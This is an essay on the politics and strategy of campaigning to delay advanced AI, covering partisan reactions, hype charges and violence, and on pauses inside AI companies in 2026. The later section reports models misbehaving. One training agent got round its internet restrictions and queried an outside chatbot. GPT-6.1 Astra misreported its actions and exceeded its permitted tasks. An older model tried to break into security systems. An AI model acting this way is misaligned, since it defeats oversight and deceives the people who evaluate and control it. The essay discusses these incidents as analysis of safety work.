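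Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason either to fear it or to race for it. Warnings that superintelligence could overpower every army on Earth may therefore raise *W* along with *C*. Suppose a warning raises China's *C* from 0.5 to 1.2. If the rivals are equal, that is enough for China to join a pause if it still puts *W* at 0.7, but not if the warning has also convinced it that the winner would take everything.

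## Political backlash, the charge of hype, and violence

Advocacy backfires when it makes its own goal harder to reach, as when a warning about AI gives a rival government another reason to race. Critics of the extinction case think it can also backfire at home by turning one party against AI safety, advertising the companies it attacks, attracting new people to AI development or provoking violence. They also think campaigners may lose the public's trust if no disaster comes. There is some evidence for each of these effects, but campaigners are responsible only for the part of each effect that would not have happened without their campaigning.

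### Trump, Sacks and regulatory capture

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump wrote a series of posts about AI on Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and compared it to the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over a speakerphone, Trump assured the audience that robots would not be taking over.

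Eight days later he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He probably meant AI in general, not superintelligence in the campaigners' sense. Common Dreams reports that in the same speech he ordered government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Even so, a president who refuses to rein in AI of any kind is unlikely to sign a moratorium.

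David Sacks, who was Trump's White House AI adviser until March and now chairs his council of science advisers, made a more careful argument. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his 13 September post, in which he told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that they need nobody's permission because their companies lead the field. He added that they have a commercial reason to be careful, because they could face enormous damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If they insisted on regulation first, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for instance by writing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

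Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and a chief executive who warns of extinction while racing ahead should expect to be asked why the company doesn't. But a company that slows down alone may give its rival the lead, and two companies that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust case. The fear of lawsuits cannot deter anyone from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The charge of regulatory capture makes no sense against MIRI or ControlAI, which sell no AI and want to stop the leading companies along with everyone else.

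Sacks had made the same accusation eleven months before the insiders' warnings. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The dispute seems to have started with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing and said he favoured simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups. Sacks would therefore probably also have opposed a campaign that asked only for mild rules and never mentioned extinction.

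Trump's opposition to delay predates the September warnings. Basu calls him an accelerationist from the start, and within days of returning to office in January 2025 he announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI venture. He also has money at stake. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies. The warnings probably prompted him to call the danger a hoax and blame Democrats for it, which makes it harder for a Republican in Congress to take the danger seriously without seeming disloyal.

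### Whether publicity made AI a partisan issue

Several writers had predicted that AI safety would become partisan. Two weeks before MIRI's book came out, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned that trying to build a popular movement would make the policy debate worse. The post *AI politics polarization and chaos* compared AI safety's position to that of pandemic safety just before COVID-19, and predicted that political identity would increasingly determine people's views on AI.

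Others blamed industry more than publicity for making issues partisan. According to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, companies that stood to lose from climate policy spent decades and billions of dollars making the subject look left-wing, and activists helped them by taking sides on every other cause. If so, keeping quiet protects AI safety only until somebody proposes a rule that would cost the industry money.

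Publicity does not always divide the parties. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, whose author admits to not being an expert, points out that the hole in the ozone layer never became very partisan, although everyone had heard of it. The evidence was clear and immediate, and industry helped work out a solution. Gun control, by contrast, was mostly a matter for policymakers and experts until 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. As with ozone, some AI industry leaders are asking for rules, but others in the industry are fighting them, and the danger can't be photographed from above as the ozone hole was.

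The best data on timing come from a question that pollsters have repeated since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 |
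| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

The open letters on AI risk came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats in that period, so the heavy publicity about extinction evidently did not divide the parties. Over the next three years, Democrats overtook Republicans as the more concerned party. Concern among Republicans fell by ten points, nine of them by June 2025, before MIRI's book, the bills to ban superintelligence and the insiders' warnings. Most of the change came from the most ideological people in each party. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

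Loyalty to a president who had embraced the AI industry explains this pattern better than campaigning does. Pew did not ask about extinction, but YouGov found conservatives about as worried about it in September 2026 as in 2023. They seem to have become more relaxed about AI in general, but not about the risk of extinction.

In mid-September, Trump's voters were closer to the campaigners than to him. In the Public First poll, 44% of them favoured a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. By The Blaze's figures, 61% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% of Harris voters. But Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, so many answered before Trump posted or within hours of it. The poll is therefore good evidence of what his voters thought before he told them it was a hoax, but it can't reliably show how many have changed their minds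 since.

Polls published in October show a clearer division. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. The 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll had found the opposite pattern. According to Business Insider, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI posed risks to civilisation. The questions are too different to measure how much Trump's posts contributed, and a Republican who no longer calls the risk high may still think it worth reducing.

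Extinction may still be one of the less partisan arguments for delay. In Public First's polling, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to say that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats but only four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. In Social Change Lab's British trial, the message about environmental damage made people most willing to act, so American campaigners who adopt it may energise the left but lose Republicans. Local complaints are less partisan, with about 60% of people supporting limits on new data centres, whatever their party.

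Some Republican politicians have also been open to some controls on AI. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that before the November election, Senate Republican leader John Thune and Republican senator Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block models it considers unsafe. It also mentions a bill by one Democrat and one Republican that would let the homeland security secretary shut down AI products. The administration itself imposed a similar control in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic had to block everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship.

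These Republicans will apparently restrict AI to protect national security, even though the president calls the risk of extinction a hoax. They might accept government testing and emergency powers, but they are unlikely to accept a worldwide moratorium, because it would require the United States to give up its lead.

The division could easily deepen now that Democrats have won Congress. On a podcast released four days after the election, Sacks predicted that they would create a federal AI department and use it to build a surveillance and censorship state. Abdul El-Sayed, a new Democratic senator from Michigan, had campaigned for a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum". But Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same event against uncontrolled AI in September, and few Americans in the October poll thought that either party was better at handling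 AI. Campaigners who want to keep the issue from becoming partisan need Republican sponsors for their bills more urgently than additional Democratic ones.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics on the left think the warnings help to sell AI. Richard Seymour's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, for example, is titled *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. This is nearly the opposite of Trump's suspicion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

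In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, explains how warnings of extinction could help sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at about a trillion dollars each. To justify those valuations, they must seem to own the most powerful technology in history, and the power to end civilisation sounds greater than any other. Customers may also reason that a technology this powerful can handle their email. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

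An obvious test of the hype charge is whether people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Soares and Yudkowsky want the whole industry to stop. A former employee may still own shares, but someone who wanted the shares to rise would be unlikely to ask the New York City Council for a slowdown.

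This is strong evidence that the warnings are not simply a trick, but Serazio never said they were. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, makes a complaint that applies even if the warnings are sincere. He argues that AI's boosters and doomers both proclaim its awesome power, and that journalists believe both groups because their members work in the industry. When Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow". Ball wants reporters to consult other experts, such as linguists and cognitive scientists, and he has a point about questions like whether a chatbot is conscious. But people who build and test AI systems are better placed than linguists to know whether a model has tried to escape from a test.

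The warnings don't seem to make the public want AI, which is the part of the hype charge that matters for a campaign. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned in September that AI could threaten human survival. It also found no sign that they had become keener on AI, since 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down. The conservative site Townhall, which opposes regulation, suggested in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) that Harvard Business School should teach the warnings as an example of how not to market a product.

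Serazio's own research also weakens his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency. Companies evidently prefer to present AI as a helpful assistant when they pay for advertising.

Investors may react differently from the public. An investor who expects no new laws could be pleased to hear that a company's models are dangerously capable. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing share prices before and after prominent warnings, though the warnings in September 2026 came with calls for regulation that should have lowered prices. The industry also had ways of attracting money other than warnings. ChatGPT gained its first hundred million users before the open letters of 2023, because people could try it and see what it did.

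Even if the charge that warnings about AI are advertising is mostly wrong, it hurts campaigners who rely on admissions by company leaders, as ControlAI's statement and the Sanders and Casar bill do. Only about half of Americans thought those leaders were sincere. Salon calls the talk of AI escaping control an "accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch", meaning that it lets companies blame a machine for harm that their own decisions caused. Campaigners can avoid most of this suspicion by quoting people who have left the industry and by insisting that companies pay for the damage their systems do.

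### Talk of power and the founding of AI companies

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people who feared superintelligence spent years persuading others that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading companies. In his view, they then continued almost the same strategy and began persuading Western governments of the same two things.

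The history of the companies supports him fairly well. DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that MIRI, under its former name, organised in 2010. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want to leave such a dangerous technology to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman had written to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He was no doubt mocking a critic, but he also had firsthand knowledge of these events.

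These founders all heard that AI would be powerful and dangerous, and concluded that they should build it before somebody less careful did. Tan's "saviour premium" applies to companies as well as countries.

The evidence about governments is weaker. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It was mainly worried about losing to China. Britain, by contrast, responded to the extinction warnings of 2023 by holding an international summit on AI safety and founding an institute to test frontier models. China announced in 2017 that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, soon after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's victories probably impressed Chinese officials more than any warning did, although DeepMind had found its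 early investor at MIRI's conference.

AI would have advanced without these warnings. Google already had a large research group, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. Cheap computing power and the prospect of profit would eventually have attracted other companies. Perhaps the warnings brought frontier AI forward by a year or two and put more people who worry about safety in leading positions. Those people later signed the statement on extinction and called for a slowdown, so the warnings may have helped efforts to delay AI as well as speeding it up.

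If the early warnings brought AI forward by two years, that was a large loss, but no decision made now can recover the time. It is a reason to stop campaigning only if new warnings would also speed up AI. Most people who could found or fund a frontier company have already heard that AI may become extremely powerful, and voters hearing it for the first time don't have the means to build a data centre. Officials in a government that does not yet expect superintelligence are most likely to repeat the founders' reasoning, so campaigners should think hardest about what they tell them.

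Quiet technical work, like public campaigning, can be blamed for speeding up AI. Researchers who worried about alignment helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, which made ChatGPT pleasant enough for ordinary people to use.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) names the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama. According to Abrams, Moreno-Gama had told the makers of a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, and he had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

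Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. Islamic State and some white supremacist groups have used apocalyptic ideas in this way. Abrams therefore wants AI leaders to be open about risks but avoid doom-laden language.

Apocalyptic beliefs very rarely lead to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. But a campaign that reaches millions of people may reach a few who are already close to violence, and any one of them could kill someone.

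It is harder to say whose statements influenced the people who made threats. Most of the apocalyptic statements that Abrams quotes come from the industry, including Altman and Musk, so a person could have learned that AI might kill everyone without hearing from a campaigner. Some people would also have attacked the technology industry for other reasons. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial society was a disaster, and he started long before anybody campaigned about AI. Without the argument that AI could cause human extinction, there might have been fewer threats against AI executives in particular, but there would probably still have been some.

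Calmer language would help only a little. Abrams approvingly quotes Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion, and speakers can leave out lurid details. But if someone soberly believes that AI will probably kill everyone, their message is alarming however calmly they deliver it, and they could make it reassuring only by hiding that belief.

Campaigners have more control over what they ask people to do. Yudkowsky has long argued that violence by individuals would not stop AI, because other developers would carry on, and that only governments acting under an international agreement could stop them all. MIRI and ControlAI ask for treaties and laws, and PauseAI tells its protesters to stay peaceful. Anyone who accepted their analysis would have no reason to think killing a chief executive would save anyone. Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes on data centres makes this position easier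 to misunderstand.

Anger is a more difficult problem. It predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial, so campaigners have a reason to accuse particular companies of gambling with people's lives. That accusation may bring many people to a lawful protest, but it may also give a violent person a target. Campaigners could direct the anger at company decisions and the politicians who allow them, rather than at executives personally. Nobody has tested whether that makes an attack less likely, but it should lose them little support.

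An attack also damages the case for delay, which would be a harmful radical flank effect. Politicians who meet campaigners may fear that people will associate them with the attacker, and companies can present every critic as a security threat.

### If no disaster comes

Opponents are already accusing the campaigners of raising a false alarm. In a September post, Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same ones who said climate change would, according to Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters "we've all seen this movie before". He said that everyone claims we will be dead in ten years and that the president is pointing out we won't be. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who worries mostly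 about present harms, makes a similar complaint from the left. She said in an interview that the singularity, the moment when AI supposedly outgrows human control, has "been coming for decades now".

Johnson changed what the insiders had said. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. If the true figure is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving until 2036, in which case Hubinger will look foolish to anyone who remembers the warning but not the probability.

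A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would not deserve to lose much trust if the decade passed safely. A listener who began by thinking it equally likely that the forecaster was right and that there was no danger at all should still think it 47% likely that the forecaster was right. If the forecast had been 50%, the figure would fall to 33%, and if it had been 95%, to about 5%. A cautious warning can therefore stay credible through many safe years, unlike a confident one with a date attached.

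MIRI is very confident in its warning but does not give a date. The warning applies only once somebody builds superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody does would not prove it wrong, but people who have heard it for ten years may lose patience anyway. If a government moratorium prevented superintelligence and nothing terrible happened, many people would also conclude that the danger had never been real.

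Smaller predictions can help because people can see whether they come true. Researchers who had long warned that AI systems would deceive their evaluators or break out of tests gained credibility in the summer of 2026, when models did these things. A campaigner who says what is likely to go wrong next year gives the public a fair way to judge the larger warning, but also risks being publicly wrong much sooner.

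The public does not seem to have stopped listening so far, since Quinnipiac's figure of 73% came more than three years after the open letters of 2023. Staying silent could also damage researchers' credibility. If people learned after a serious AI disaster that safety researchers had privately expected it, they would have little reason to trust those researchers about what to do next.

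## Safety research and pauses inside AI companies

In 2026, tests and monitoring inside AI companies slowed frontier development more than any bill did. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on their most capable models several times, without an order from any government. People who prefer quiet technical work can cite these delays as evidence that such work can slow AI without a public campaign. The strength of that evidence depends on what caused each delay, how much work it affected and what competitors did in the meantime.

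### The argument for working inside a company

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence of this work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to throwing dice with fixed odds. He also thinks a careful company can improve the others by publishing safety methods they can copy and by attracting engineers who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

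If he is right, safety research can spread without a law or any public alarm. But he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI followed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators at OpenAI include METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and they can see source code, training data and unfinished models where an evaluation requires it. But OpenAI had also agreed to independent assessments in an accord with the White House, so competition for engineers cannot be the only reason the practice spread.

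Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over its competitors when it is ahead of them, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's first delay followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models meant for release. The main reasons the company gave were the break-in and preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and Astra's release slipped by some weeks.

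Only the evidence about Astra came from quiet technical work. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and OpenAI learned of it only a week after it happened. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. An accident therefore revealed at least part of what a test should have revealed.

OpenAI's monitoring worked better in September, though still not well. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI gave up training that model and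 paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is the best example of testing alone causing a delay. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. OpenAI shelved it the day before the company's annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety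 and alignment always involve a trade-off. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

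| Company and month | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that got round its internet restrictions | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved, with a later version out in November |
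| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

There may well be more delays of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that its requirements slow releases.

These delays are short, so they don't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. On the strictest version of the break-even calculation, a six-week delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, and an 11-day delay by about 0.02. Both figures assume that everyone's progress slips by the full length of the delay. If competitors carry on, the world loses less of AI's benefits but also gains less time.

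### What competitors did

OpenAI's competitors did carry on. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said that it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), but the pause that OpenAI began later that month covered only its own models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders later mentioned the pause's competitive disadvantage and said they did not know whether other laboratories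 had comparable standards.

A company that worries about this can also withdraw its promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic had already faced a dispute over a promise in May 2025, when it released the first model that needed its third level of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not defined the fourth level in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment.

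Yet in November Anthropic alone delayed the release of its next model, by six weeks, nine months after explaining why delaying alone could be dangerous. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so the delay used up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, jumped on the news. One rise in a new share's price proves little, but it gives executives some reason to doubt that investors will always punish caution.

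Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant developers joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A worldwide agreement would remove only one of his reasons, that authoritarian states might build AI first. The others are AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, so his answer may well be no.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards so that a careful company does not fall behind. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of capability. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's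 because they come from its private code. Rival companies therefore face much the same verification problem as rival governments.

Another weakness is that some of these delays held back a release but not development. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report of 24 November, describes internal models at both companies that are far more powerful than anything they sell and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use such a model to build a stronger one, and outsiders would know less about it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. For anyone who fears loss of control, the pauses in training therefore matter more than the shelved release.

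### How far the research has come

OpenAI's account of Astra gives one reason for optimism about alignment. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting security systems around them. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get into those systems in 56% of trials when run without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra also refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol.

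OpenAI published these results on 1 September and called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month, another OpenAI model had bypassed the restrictions on its internet access, even though its training rewards had correctly penalised this behaviour. Astra's intended successor had also proved more deceptive than Astra. Researchers can evidently make a model behave much better than the last one, but they cannot yet rely on the next model to behave as well.

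OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolating its models and restricting their access. It also wants to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats these as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as the ones for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

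Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and many people had hoped it would show whether a model was secretly pursuing goals of its own. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring its running models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

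This is real progress, but it suits a short delay better than a long one. A monitor that catches many bad actions makes the next few models safer. People who expect a superintelligence to hide its intentions wanted something closer to a complete account, which is no longer the team's main goal.

METR, the evaluation group, has provided the most useful outside judgement. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section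 in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Both camps can cite the October review. Opponents of delay can reasonably say that an independent evaluator thought the risk was low. But a low risk that depends on weak capabilities will not stay low for long if capabilities grow as fast as they did in 2026. If METR is right, safety research will have to replace weak capabilities as the main protection within the next few generations of models, and nobody has shown that it can do so in time. This argument for delay comes from technical reviewers and is stronger than most of the predictions that campaigners make.

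According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Amodei is more confident, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would find out in time if it couldn't.

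### Whether alignment work speeds up dangerous AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that alignment research can bring dangerous systems closer. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers, easier to build on, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse within a day of its 2016 launch, far fewer people would have wanted it. He compares alignment methods with the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

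Nielsen adds in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that even an obedient superintelligence could help someone discover a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. On this view, alignment removes the danger of a disobedient superintelligence but makes this kind of misuse easier.

The history of Astra fits his argument well. OpenAI delayed the model until its alignment and safeguards were good enough, then released it. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the alignment was not good enough. Under such a rule, every improvement in alignment brings the next release forward. Fixing the faults that Jain described is also worth a lot of money, because a business will hesitate to give an agent access to its files if the agent exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

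One reply to Nielsen's argument is that many developers would not have waited for better alignment before releasing their models. If a company would release a badly aligned model anyway, alignment research makes the model safer without bringing its release forward much. The argument is therefore strongest for careful companies and for faults that customers notice, since a model that deceives its evaluators but serves its users well can sell without alignment research.

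The argument is also much weaker for testing and monitoring. A test that reveals a dangerous ability gives a company a reason to wait. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and reports that securing its research systems caused great cost and delay. A safety researcher who accepts Nielsen's argument could move from making models more obedient to finding out what they do wrong. The argument would still partly apply, since the company may well use the results to fix the product.

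Alignment work that speeds up AI can still be worth doing if it lowers the risk enough. Suppose an extra year would let other researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk. A project that brings superintelligence a year closer would then have to remove at least a tenth itself to make up for the lost year. Some projects probably do and others don't. Researchers doing quiet technical work rarely attempt this estimate before they start, even though campaigners constantly face demands to show that their work does more good than harm.

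Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic as a whole. He thinks that by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, it encourages its competitors to race on both capabilities and safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are still inadequate. Amodei in effect replies that the others would be racing anyway. That is much more plausible in 2026 than when he founded the company.

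### Whether quiet work can stay quiet

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

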